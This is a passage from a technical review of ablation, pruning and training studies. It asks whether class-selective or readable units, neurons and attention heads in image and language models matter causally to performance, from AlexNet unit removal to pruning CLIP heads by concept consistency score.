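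Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, choosing them to hurt a given class as much as possible. Removing the first five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by over 40. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. This shows that a class can depend on a handful of units, but not that those units are the selective ones, because the researchers chose them by how much their removal hurt the class.

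Training also affects how concentrated the damage is. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout in the last convolutional layer, switching off half of its feature maps at random for each batch of images. The layer then had far fewer interpretable units, and its largest class drops were much smaller, but the network's accuracy fell by 2%. The largest class drops in the layer below increased, so some of the dependence on individual units had moved there.

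### Comparing units within a layer

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) removed growing numbers of neurons, in order of their scores, to allow for redundancy. They later renamed the paper *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*. Their networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers for MNIST and FashionMNIST (a similar set of clothing pictures) and four for CIFAR-10. They averaged each result over 35 or 50 networks with different starting weights to reduce the influence of chance.

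They reduced each neuron's output to two states, active and inactive, and ranked neurons by several scores. One was the mutual information between the neuron's state and the class. Another was a version of class selectivity based on KL divergence:

KL selectivity = max over classes y of D( P(T | y) ‖ P(T) )

Here T is the neuron's state and D is the KL divergence. The score is high if the neuron behaves very differently on at least one class than on pictures in general. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is active on every picture of one class and on nothing else scores log₂(1 / 0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits. A neuron that does the same for five classes scores log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. Mutual information is instead higher for the five-class neuron (1 bit) than for the single-class one (about 0.47 bits).

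Amjad and colleagues began by ranking all the neurons of a network together and removing the lowest-scoring ones first. If mutual information were a sign of importance, this should have done less damage than removing neurons at random. In the MNIST networks it did more damage, and far more in those trained with dropout. Removing neurons with low KL selectivity first did slightly less damage than random removal, but this advantage disappeared in other settings, including FashionMNIST. Removing neurons in groups therefore did not overturn Morcos's result.

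The result changed when they ranked and removed neurons within one layer at a time. In networks with ReLU activations, removing high-scoring neurons usually did more damage than removing random ones, and removing low-scoring neurons usually did less. One exception was the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks, where removing the neurons with the lowest KL selectivity did more damage than removing random ones.

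Neurons in the first hidden layer scored low because they extracted general features, but the second layer couldn't recognise anything without them. A ranking across the whole network put these neurons at the bottom, so removing the lowest scorers emptied the first layer. Amjad and colleagues call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

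A small invented example shows the reversal:

| Neuron | Layer | Score | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | First | 0.2 | 6 |
| C | Second | 0.7 | 1 |
| D | Second | 0.8 | 2 |

In each layer, the neuron with the higher score does more damage. Across all four, the rank correlation between score and damage is −0.6.

Simpson's paradox can't explain all of Morcos's results, because Morcos also looked within layers and found either a negative relationship or none. The positive relationship in the fully connected networks may reflect which neurons were active rather than which were readable. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 neurons appeared to be active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. In such a layer, any score that separates active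 neurons from inactive ones would predict importance well, whether or not it measures readability.

In the fourth hidden layer, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the 500 neurons, starting with the highest scores, before the network lost its ability to classify. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. The high-scoring neurons in this layer carried useful information, but most of them were dispensable as long as the others remained.

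Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks with sigmoid activations, which limit each neuron's output to between 0 and 1. The same was true of networks trained with dropout and batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in most of their convolutional networks, and found that it made feature maps less class-selective and the network more robust to removals. This may be one reason the two studies differ.

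In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) applied the layer-by-layer comparison to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). For a given class, they divided the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by selectivity and magnitude. Selectivity was the difference between a unit's average activation on the class and on other classes, and magnitude was its average activation on all images. They then set one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking of the 1,000 classes.

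Removing the group of units with the highest selectivity and magnitude did the most damage in all four networks. In AlexNet and VGG16, few other groups mattered. When Hayne and colleagues removed this group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer, the bookcase class fell nearly 300 places on average. For the junco, a small bird, the drop never exceeded 60 places in any layer. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, some other groups also mattered, and in MobileNetV2 groups with high activity were consistently important.

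Hayne and colleagues think this explains why selectivity alone had seemed to predict importance so poorly. Some of the most selective units activate strongly and matter a great deal, while others activate weakly and barely matter, so the average effect of removing them is small. The selectivity index ignores response strength, so it doesn't distinguish between these two groups. Strong activation isn't enough either, since removing highly active groups with low selectivity had little effect in AlexNet and VGG16. Hayne and colleagues measured damage only to the preferred class, so their results support Zhou's claim about individual classes but leave open whether these units matter more to the network's overall accuracy.

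They also found readable information that the networks didn't seem to need. Probes could recognise a class accurately from units that responded less to that class than to others, but removing those units did not affect the network's ability to identify it.

Studies that remove groups of units tuned to a broader category also find specific damage. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes removing face-selective units from a network. The more strongly these units responded, the larger the recognition deficit (correlation magnitude 0.61). Silencing face-selective units in the first five layers also sharply reduced the sixth layer's response to faces relative to other categories. Unlike a measurement of accuracy alone, this result is evidence that the early units feed the later ones.

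### Selectivity for features and objects

Selectivity for features instead of classes, the gap that Morcos acknowledged, turned out to matter. Jumpei Ukita tested orientation selectivity in *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition* (2018). An orientation-selective filter responds to edges at a particular angle, as many cells in the visual cortex do. According to Amjad and colleagues, Ukita found that removing orientation-selective filters from shallow layers did more harm than removing unselective ones, while removing filters from deeper layers had little effect overall.

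Morcos found the negative correlation with class selectivity in shallow layers. A filter for vertical edges is active on pictures of almost every class, so its class selectivity is low even though people can describe it easily. If such filters are among the most important in a shallow layer, then important units there will tend to score low on class selectivity and high on orientation selectivity. Ukita's finding and Morcos's are compatible, and whether interpretable units matter more depends on which kind of interpretability the score measures.

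The importance of a tuned unit can also depend on the training images. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* compares a conventionally trained network with one whose training imitates early human visual development. In the second network, removing first-layer units with low colour sensitivity was relatively more harmful than removing those with high sensitivity, and the difference was larger than in the conventionally trained network. The same was true of units tuned to coarse patterns compared with those tuned to fine ones.

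In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) first identified the most important units for each class and then checked how well those units matched visual concepts. To measure importance, they took a VGG-16 network from earlier work on Places and removed the 512 units in its last convolutional layer one at a time. After each removal, they measured how well the network could still tell each of the 365 scene classes from all the others, on a scale where guessing gives 50%.

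The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy at choosing among all 365 classes only fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. When Bau and colleagues kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, but accuracy across all classes fell to 2.1%.

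The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing a class's top 20 units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%. So for any one class, about 20 units in this layer are necessary for most of the network's performance and nearly sufficient for it. For ski resorts, Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the accuracy loss on separate validation images, so chance fluctuations in the validation results couldn't have influenced the ranking.

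They then counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important. Units that were important to more classes had higher Network Dissection scores, and units important to one class or none were less interpretable. All the units were in the same layer, so depth can't explain the relationship. Differences in activity might explain some of it, because a unit that is hardly ever active is unlikely to match a concept or to matter to any class.

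This seems to conflict with Zhou's finding that removing units with high concept scores did less damage to overall accuracy, but the studies used different networks and different measures. The 365 classes have 1,460 top-four places in total, an average of just under three for each of the 512 units. A snow detector in the top four for ten wintry scenes would therefore count as important to unusually many classes. Removing it might still have little effect on average accuracy, since the other 355 classes would be largely unaffected. A place in the top four also shows only the unit's rank, not how much accuracy fell when it was removed.

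The snow detector responds to several scene classes, so its class selectivity would be moderate at most, however well it matches labelled snow. *Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks* gives a similar explanation for why music-selective units in an audio network were important for recognising natural sounds in general.

In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues used a network that generates pictures of churches and ranked the 512 units of one layer by their concept score for trees. Removing the top 20 reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 generated images, while buildings and other objects stayed the same. In some pictures, the network filled in walls and windows that the trees had covered. This is better evidence that units affect the concepts they are labelled with, because the researchers picked the units without looking at the effect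 of removing them. But it doesn't show that tree units matter more to the generator than units without a clear label.

They also forced 20 door units to be highly active at chosen places in the picture. The network added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited the spot, but almost never to trees or the sky. Whether the door units produced a door depended on activity in the rest of the network.

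### Facts and definitions

Much of the dispute between Morcos and Zhou is about what "important" means. Suppose that removing unit A lowers a network's accuracy by 20 points on one of 365 scene classes and has no effect on the others, while removing unit B lowers accuracy by 1 point on every class. Measured by the largest drop on any class, A is 20 times as important as B. But A's loss averages 0.055 points across all classes, so B is about 18 times as important for overall accuracy. Someone who wants to shrink the network should keep B, while someone studying how it recognises bedrooms will learn more from a unit like A.

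Class selectivity favours units like A almost by construction. Removing a unit that responds to one class mostly reduces accuracy on that class, so the losses are concentrated even if their total is small. Zhou's correlations therefore show that selectivity is a good predictor of which classes will lose accuracy but, as Morcos also found, a poor predictor of the total loss.

Studies also disagree on the factual question of whether more selective units matter more to overall performance than less selective units in the same layer. Amjad found that they usually did in fully connected ReLU networks, and Morcos found that they did not in convolutional ones. Leavitt and Morcos attribute the difference to redundancy. Redundancy probably contributes, but when Amjad removed neurons across the whole network, the results agreed with Morcos's even though many neurons were removed at once. The studies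 also differ in architecture, use of batch normalisation and selectivity measure, so their results alone can't show which of these is responsible.

The effect of removing selective units may also depend on when in training researchers remove them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* reports that removing class-selective neurons does more damage in the first epochs (passes through the training data) than later. A test on the finished network would miss any role these neurons play only early in training.

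As Leavitt and Morcos emphasise, all of these removals show how a network performs without a unit that was present throughout its training, but not whether it needed to develop selective units in the first place. The bed unit matters to AlexNet's recognition of bedrooms because later layers learned to use it, but a network that never had one might have learned to recognise bedrooms equally well. Testing this requires changing how selective the units become during training.

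## Training networks to be more or less selective

*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested whether image classifiers need class-selective units by making units more or less selective during training.

### A penalty on selectivity

The class selectivity index changes smoothly with a network's weights, so training can push it up or down. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to minimise

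loss = cross-entropy − α × S

Cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error, is low when the network gives the right class a high probability. S is the selectivity of the units, averaged within each layer and then across layers so that layers with many units don't dominate. It excludes the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, lowering S from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13.

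Leavitt and Morcos trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and a ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with 20 copies of each network at each value of α. They could reduce selectivity a long way before accuracy suffered much:

| Network | Ordinary selectivity | Reduced selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2 points |
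| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | −2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | −1 point |

The gain in ResNet18 was from 51.6% to 53.6%. Once its selectivity fell below about 0.10, accuracy dropped below that of the ordinary network.

Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest reward tested, α = 0.1, significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%. In ResNet20, the reward also left many units permanently inactive, but accuracy stayed low when Leavitt and Morcos switched to an activation function that prevents this, so inactive units alone don't explain the damage. At α = 0.7, ResNet20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy, yet most of its units still responded to over 80% of pictures, so they weren't getting high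 selectivity scores by responding to very few.

This loss of accuracy doesn't show that selective units are useless, because the reward applies to every unit, including early ones that would otherwise detect edges or textures common to many classes. However, accuracy also fell when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity only in the last three layers, where class-selective units should be most useful. Ordinary training may already make those layers about as selective as is useful.

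Penalising class selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and had little or no effect on ResNet20's. In the last three layers, the same penalty lowered ResNet20's accuracy. It raised ResNet18's by less than half a percentage point, and only when the penalty was weak. Class selectivity therefore seems less necessary in early layers than in late ones.

The effect of changing selectivity also depends on how performance is measured. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* reports that Leavitt and Morcos later found that lowering selectivity made networks more robust to natural disturbances of the images, while raising it made them more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network.

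### Where the selectivity went

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity out of individual units and into combinations of them. Suppose there are ten classes, and unit u1 is active only on dogs and u2 only on cats, each with an activation of 1. Both have a selectivity of 1. The network could replace them with

a = u1 + u2

b = u1 − u2 + 1

The selectivity of a is 0.8 and that of b is about 0.38, so the average falls from 1 to 0.59. But no information is lost, because a later layer can recover u1 as (a + b − 1) / 2.

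Leavitt and Morcos checked in two ways whether the penalty had only rearranged selectivity. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares the activations of two networks while ignoring rotations, constant shifts and other reversible linear changes. If the penalty had only rearranged selectivity, penalised networks should differ from ordinary ones no more than they differ from each other. They differed more from ordinary networks at every penalty strength except the weakest one in ResNet18.

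That comparison shows that the activations changed, but not that selectivity fell. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the rotation of its activations with the highest average selectivity. They subtracted each direction's minimum so that an added constant like the one in b couldn't mask selectivity. The stronger the penalty, the less selectivity they could recover, so the penalty had removed at least some of it. The measure is an average over all directions in a layer, though, so a few highly selective directions could have survived.

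In the last two convolutional layers of both ResNets, the recoverable selectivity barely changed. Much of it may have moved into combinations of units. This is unsurprising so close to the output, because the output layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the units before it.

### What one network uses and what any network needs

Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to perform well. In a later position paper, they added that class selectivity may be "a red herring" for understanding how networks function. That claim goes further than the experiment can support, because a network can rely on a property even if it could have performed well without it.

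Take a task with four equally common classes. Network A has four units, each with an activation of 1 on one class and 0 on the others, and each unit's activation is the score for its class. Network B has only two units. One is active on classes 1 and 2, and the other on classes 1 and 3, so every class has its own pattern:

| Class | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
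| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks can classify every picture correctly, but the units have a selectivity of 1 in A and 0.5 in B, so the task doesn't require fully selective units. But if a researcher zeroes A's unit for class 1, all four of A's scores are zero on pictures of that class, and A can only guess.

One network that does equally well without selective units is enough to disprove the claim that every network needs them. The penalised ResNet18 shows that this architecture does not need an average selectivity of 0.35 to reach 51.6% on Tiny ImageNet. But testing whether a particular network uses its selective units requires intervening on that network itself.

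Someone auditing a particular model mainly needs to know what that model uses. The training experiments are more relevant to general theories of how networks recognise images. They also show that finding selective units in ordinary networks is weak evidence that the task requires them.

Leavitt and Morcos also changed only class selectivity. A network with an average class selectivity near zero could still have many other readable units, such as edge detectors. Their results show that class-selective units are largely dispensable, but leave open whether the same is true of readable units in general.

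### Selectivity in the first epochs

If networks can do without class-selective units, it is puzzling that ordinary training produces them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks during training on ImageNet. Average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the successive modules that make up the network's layers. It fell over the next few epochs in the first three and settled at a lower level, but stayed high in the last.

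The researchers then removed units at different points in training, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from removing units in random order. In the first and third modules, removing selective units did more harm in the early epochs than later, and the trend was similar but less clear in the second. In all three modules, though, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch. In the last module, removing selective units did more damage than random removal throughout training.

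The researchers also penalised selectivity in the first three modules with α = −20. When the penalty applied from the start, accuracy was much lower and did not recover while the penalty remained. When it began after five epochs, the network did almost as well as one trained without the penalty. Starting it after just one epoch also had little effect on accuracy.

This seems to contradict Leavitt and Morcos, who penalised selectivity throughout training and sometimes gained accuracy. The strength of the penalty partly explains the difference. Their ResNet18 did best at α = −1, and a penalty of that strength from the start of training made little difference to ResNet-50. The harm to ResNet-50 appeared at −5 and was greater at −10 and −20. The values aren't strictly comparable across networks and datasets, but a weak penalty probably leaves enough selectivity for early learning. A trained network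 can then work well with little selectivity even if selective units helped it learn.

It is less clear that the first epoch is a critical period. When the researchers switched the penalty off after four epochs, the network caught up by epoch 20. It may have developed selective units later than usual, or learned without them.

The early damage might also come from the size of the penalty rather than from a lack of selective units. A network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of about 6.9. If its average selectivity were 0.4, the penalty would add 20 × 0.4 = 8, so training could at first reduce the loss more by making units unselective than by learning to classify. After five epochs, the network already has useful features to preserve. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs was also harmful, even at α = 1, which suggests that pushing selectivity in either direction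 disrupts early training. Testing an equally strong early penalty on an unrelated property would help separate these explanations.

The researchers speculate that this happens because the network behaves almost linearly at first. The activations of its early and late modules would then be very similar, so late layers could use class-selective features from early layers as crude shortcuts to the answer.

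### The cost of readable components

More recent work trains networks to be interpretable by standards other than class selectivity. Much of it aims for monosemantic neurons, which each respond to only one thing. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes conflicting findings on whether such neurons help or hurt performance and calls the question unsettled.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, found that the main drawback of making neurons readable in small language models was that the network had to be larger. They trained 35 five-layer models on simple children's stories, varying the number of neurons in each MLP block and how many could be active at once. In their main model, each block had 8,192 neurons, at most 8 of them active for any token, and the neurons' average automated interpretability score was 0.866, where chance is 0.5. An ordinary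 model with only 1,024 neurons per block predicted text equally well but scored 0.605. An ordinary model with 8,192 scored 0.667, so most of the gain came from limiting how many neurons were active rather than from adding neurons.

Across the 35 models, the prediction loss closely followed

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP blocks in multiples of 256 neurons and K is the number of neurons that can be active. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the blocks 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a route to larger readable models, though they tested it only on very small ones.

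In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections between neurons instead. They trained language models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit uses nine connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One of its neurons detects opening quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the result forward.

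When the total number of weights was held constant, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models had smaller circuits and were more capable, but sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reported that as of November 2026 it was still difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

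Small circuits may also be a poor measure of how well people understand a model. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the method used to find circuits also found one of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit for the sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10. Some nodes also responded to different things in the isolated circuit than in the full model. The paper considers this a flaw in the search method, not evidence against sparse training.

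*DUNE* (2026) splits the neurons of an already trained network into more readable subunits without changing its accuracy. Earlier methods lost up to 7 percentage points. Since the network's outputs don't change, such a gain in readability can't show whether readable units were necessary for the network's performance.

None of these studies tests whether the more readable components of a network are also the more important ones. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (Ranka, Pandere and D'souza, 2026) comes closer because it measures how changes in training affect both readability and causal effect. The researchers arranged the units of an image-classifying transformer on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbours. For each of 20 classes, they took the 16 units most active on that class and copied their activations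 from a picture of the class into the network's processing of a different picture. Without the penalty, this changed the output 1.68 times as much as doing the same with 16 random units. The ratio rose to 2.79 with the strongest penalty, which also lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

Training made some units more influential relative to random ones, but average class selectivity barely changed, rising from 0.234 to 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the selectivity of the 16 units that Ranka and colleagues tested for each class could have changed without much effect on the average over all units.

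## Pruning CLIP's attention heads by concept consistency

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) tested whether CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, depends most on its readable parts. Experiments that change how readable a network becomes in training don't show this for an ordinary network. The researchers scored each attention head by how well its text descriptions fit a single concept, then pruned the highest-scoring heads and, separately, the lowest-scoring ones. CLIP usually lost more accuracy without the high-scoring heads. But the two groups differed in size and in their depth in the network, so readability may not explain the whole gap.

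### How CLIP's heads get their descriptions

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both turn their input into a vector in the same space. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the similarity of an image I and a text t as the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(I, t) = ⟨M_image(I), M_text(t)⟩ / (‖M_image(I)‖ ‖M_text(t)‖)

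Training makes each image more similar to its own caption and less similar to the other captions in the batch. This lets CLIP sort images into classes that nobody trained it to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. To sort pictures of dogs by breed, a researcher encodes one sentence per breed, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and CLIP picks the breed whose sentence is most similar to each picture.

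The image encoder in these studies is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, the class token, gathers information from the patches. A linear projection P then maps its final vector into the space that images and texts share. The class token's residual stream is a sum, so, apart from a normalisation step, the image's representation is a sum too:

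M_image(I) = P(initial vector) + Σ P(attention outputs) + Σ P(MLP outputs)

Each attention output is in turn a sum over heads, so each head contributes a vector directly to the representation. Researchers can compare this vector with texts.

Most of these direct contributions hardly affect the result. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the MLP blocks in ViT-L-14, a large model, with their averages, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference. Early heads may still be important because later layers use their output, but Gandelsman and colleagues didn't analyze these indirect effects.

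To describe the heads in the last four layers, they wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with a head's direct contributions on many images and a pool of 3,498 descriptions, which the researchers had ChatGPT write. It then repeats three steps:

- Find the description along whose direction the head's output varies most from image to image.
- Add that description to the head's list.
- Remove its direction from the head's outputs and from all the other descriptions.

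Suppose a head's output varies a lot along "red" and a little along "round", and the pool also contains "reddish", which has a similar direction to "red". TextSpan picks "red" first. Once it removes that direction, little of "reddish" is left, so it picks "round" next.

The first five descriptions for one head in ViT-L-14 described photos of the letters V, F, D, T and X. Those for another head described an arch, a triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. Gandelsman and colleagues then kept only the part of each head's output that 60 descriptions could capture, and replaced everything else in the representation with averages. Accuracy was still 72.77%, so the descriptions capture most of what the direct contributions add to classification.

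Other heads had lists with no obvious theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right descriptions, or that some may have a clear role only in combination. In the last two cases, a head would seem to have no theme but could still matter.

### From descriptions to a score

Madasu and colleagues used these lists to compute a concept consistency score (CCS), taking the first five TextSpan descriptions of every head in the last four layers. They gave ChatGPT five hand-labelled examples and had it label each head with the concept its descriptions share. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) then judged whether each description fitted the label. A head's CCS is the number of its five descriptions that all three models accepted.

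One head labeled "People" scores 5 because all five of its descriptions fit the label: a man, a woman, three people, a young person and playful siblings. A head labeled "Letters" scores 3 because three of its descriptions are letters and the other two are a swirling eddy and an awe-inspiring sky. A head labeled "Body parts" has one description that fits, "A leg", and four that don't, including "Inviting reading nook".

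They scored six versions of CLIP. Each model's name gives its size (B for base, L for large), image patch width in pixels, and training data. The last four layers contain 48 heads in the base models and 64 in the large ones. The share of heads that score 5 ranges from 17% in ViT-B-32-OpenAI to 33% in ViT-L-14-LAION.

To check the judges, one of the researchers rated 100 descriptions from three of the models. These ratings agreed closely with the judges', with a Cohen's kappa above 0.8 for each model (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample is small, and the only human rater was not independent of the study.

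The first version of the preprint, *Quantifying Interpretability in CLIP Models with Concept Consistency* (March 2025), used GPT-4o as the only judge. The two judges added later have a veto, so they can lower a head's score but not raise it. Yet both versions report the same pruning results and, for all six models, the same share of heads at each score. Either the new judges never rejected a description that GPT-4o had accepted, or the reported scores still come from GPT-4o alone.

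A larger problem is that a head can score 5 because its label is vague. Of the 79 heads that score 5 across the six models, 13 are labelled "Descriptions", "Descriptive" or "Visual", which could fit almost any description of a picture. The check by a human rater doesn't address this, because a person would also agree that "A meadow" is descriptive. Some of the heads counted as highly readable may therefore be no more specialised than those that score 1.

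The score also covers only part of a head's output. CCS uses five descriptions per head, while Gandelsman and colleagues used up to 60. Thoughtworks, where Howard works, reports in its article *Concept consistency score* that accuracy typically varies by only 1 to 3% when the number of descriptions changes.

### What pruning did

Madasu and colleagues pruned all the heads with a score of 5 and, in a separate run, all those with a score of 0 or 1. They set each pruned head's attention weights to zero, so the head added nothing to the residual stream. This also changes the input to later layers, unlike Gandelsman's method, which replaces only direct contributions.

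They measured zero-shot accuracy on seven datasets. The clearest success was ViT-B-16-OpenAI on Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes. Accuracy was 88.73% before pruning, 76.35% without the high-scoring heads and 87.36% without the low-scoring ones. The following table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on Food-101 and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Model | High heads | Low heads | Food-101, high pruned | Food-101, low pruned | CIFAR-10, high pruned | CIFAR-10, low pruned |
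|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32-OpenAI | 8 | 4 | 10.59 | 1.89 | 4.37 | 2.07 |
| ViT-B-32-datacomp | 11 | 8 | 3.53 | 0.89 | 1.57 | 1.64 |
| ViT-B-16-OpenAI | 10 | 4 | 12.38 | 1.37 | 14.17 | 1.66 |
| ViT-B-16-LAION | 13 | 6 | 19.09 | 5.23 | 3.91 | 7.44 |
| ViT-L-14-OpenAI | 16 | 11 | 2.32 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| ViT-L-14-LAION | 21 | 3 | 4.57 | 0.67 | 1.81 | 0.10 |

On Food-101, pruning the high-scoring heads lowered accuracy more than pruning the low-scoring heads in every model. On CIFAR-10, pruning the low-scoring heads lowered accuracy more in three of the six models. The difference was less than half a percentage point in two of those three. In the third, ViT-B-16-LAION, accuracy fell from 82.82% to 78.91% without the high-scoring heads and to 75.38% without the low-scoring heads, even though there were fewer than half as many low-scoring heads.

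Results on the other datasets were mostly similar to those on Food-101. Across six models and seven datasets, accuracy was lower without the high-scoring heads than without the low-scoring ones in 37 of 42 comparisons. The gap was especially wide on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers. There, ViT-B-16-OpenAI's accuracy fell from 49.85% to 25.49% without its high-scoring heads and to 47.27% without its low-scoring ones. Madasu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used CLIP to search for videos by text.

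As a control, they left the high-scoring heads in place, pruned the same number of other heads at random, and averaged the results over five draws. Random pruning did less damage in all the models and datasets they compared, though the gap was smaller in the larger models. This comparison is better evidence than the one with low-scoring heads because the number of pruned heads is equal.

TextSpan describes only how a head's output varies between images, but zeroing a head also removes the part of the output that is the same for every image. That constant part favours some classes over others, so removing it may cause some of the damage. Mean ablation would have kept the constant part.

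### Pruning heads by concept

Madasu and colleagues also tested whether the heads' labels predict which task pruning will harm. In Country-211, the task is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in. Pruning high-scoring location heads in ViT-B-16 lowered accuracy from 22.81% to 14.09%, while pruning heads for unrelated concepts, such as animals, had little effect. This is evidence that the labels correctly describe what the heads do, much as removing tree units from an image generator was evidence for Network Dissection's labels.

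ViT-B-16-OpenAI started at 22.81% accuracy and lost 12.09 points when Madasu and colleagues pruned all ten of its high-scoring heads. Pruning only the location heads lowered its accuracy by 8.72 points. Only one of the ten heads is labeled "Locations", and two more are labeled "Settings", so one to three heads seem to cause most of the loss on this dataset. The result for the whole group is therefore weak evidence about the other seven.

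The differences between concepts were much smaller on CIFAR-10. In ViT-B-32, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.02% without the object heads, to 87.02% without the location heads and to 87.22% without the colour heads. This order is expected for an object-recognition task, but it may partly reflect the number of heads removed, because ViT-B-32-OpenAI has three high-scoring object heads, two location heads and one colour head. The set-up must also have differed from the main experiment, where the two ViT-B-32 models start at 75.68% and 72.07% on the same dataset.

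### Unequal numbers of heads

In all six models, more heads score 5 than score 0 or 1. The difference is greatest in ViT-L-14-LAION, with 21 high-scoring heads and 3 low-scoring ones. Even if readability were unrelated to importance, pruning 21 heads would probably do more damage than pruning 3.

A rough correction is to divide each loss by the number of heads. Madasu and colleagues don't report such figures, so those that follow are this reference's own calculations from their tables and lists of heads. For ViT-B-16-LAION, they are:

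| Dataset | Loss per high-scoring head | Loss per low-scoring head |
|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 19.09 / 13 ≈ 1.47 points | 5.23 / 6 ≈ 0.87 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.91 / 13 ≈ 0.30 points | 7.44 / 6 = 1.24 points |

The high-scoring heads still matter more on Food-101, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.7. On CIFAR-10, the loss per head is about four times as large for low-scoring heads as for high-scoring ones. In ViT-L-14-LAION, the sevenfold gap on Food-101 disappears, since the loss is about 0.22 points per head in both groups.

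Pruning either group lowered accuracy in 40 of the 42 comparisons across all models and datasets. In 30 of those 40, the loss per head was larger for the high-scoring heads, so the pattern remains, though the correction weakens it.

These averages are only a rough guide, because the effect of removing several heads together may differ from the sum of their individual effects. Redundancy among the heads would inflate the average for the larger group. That average can also be too low if accuracy is already close to chance and has little further to fall. Comparing groups of equal size avoids both problems.

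The version of *Pruning the Paradox* that Madasu and colleagues presented at EMNLP in November 2025 includes such a comparison. Pruning high-scoring heads again reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, Food-101 and Country-211 substantially more than pruning the same number of low-scoring heads. The researchers conclude that the larger number of high-scoring heads can't explain their original result.

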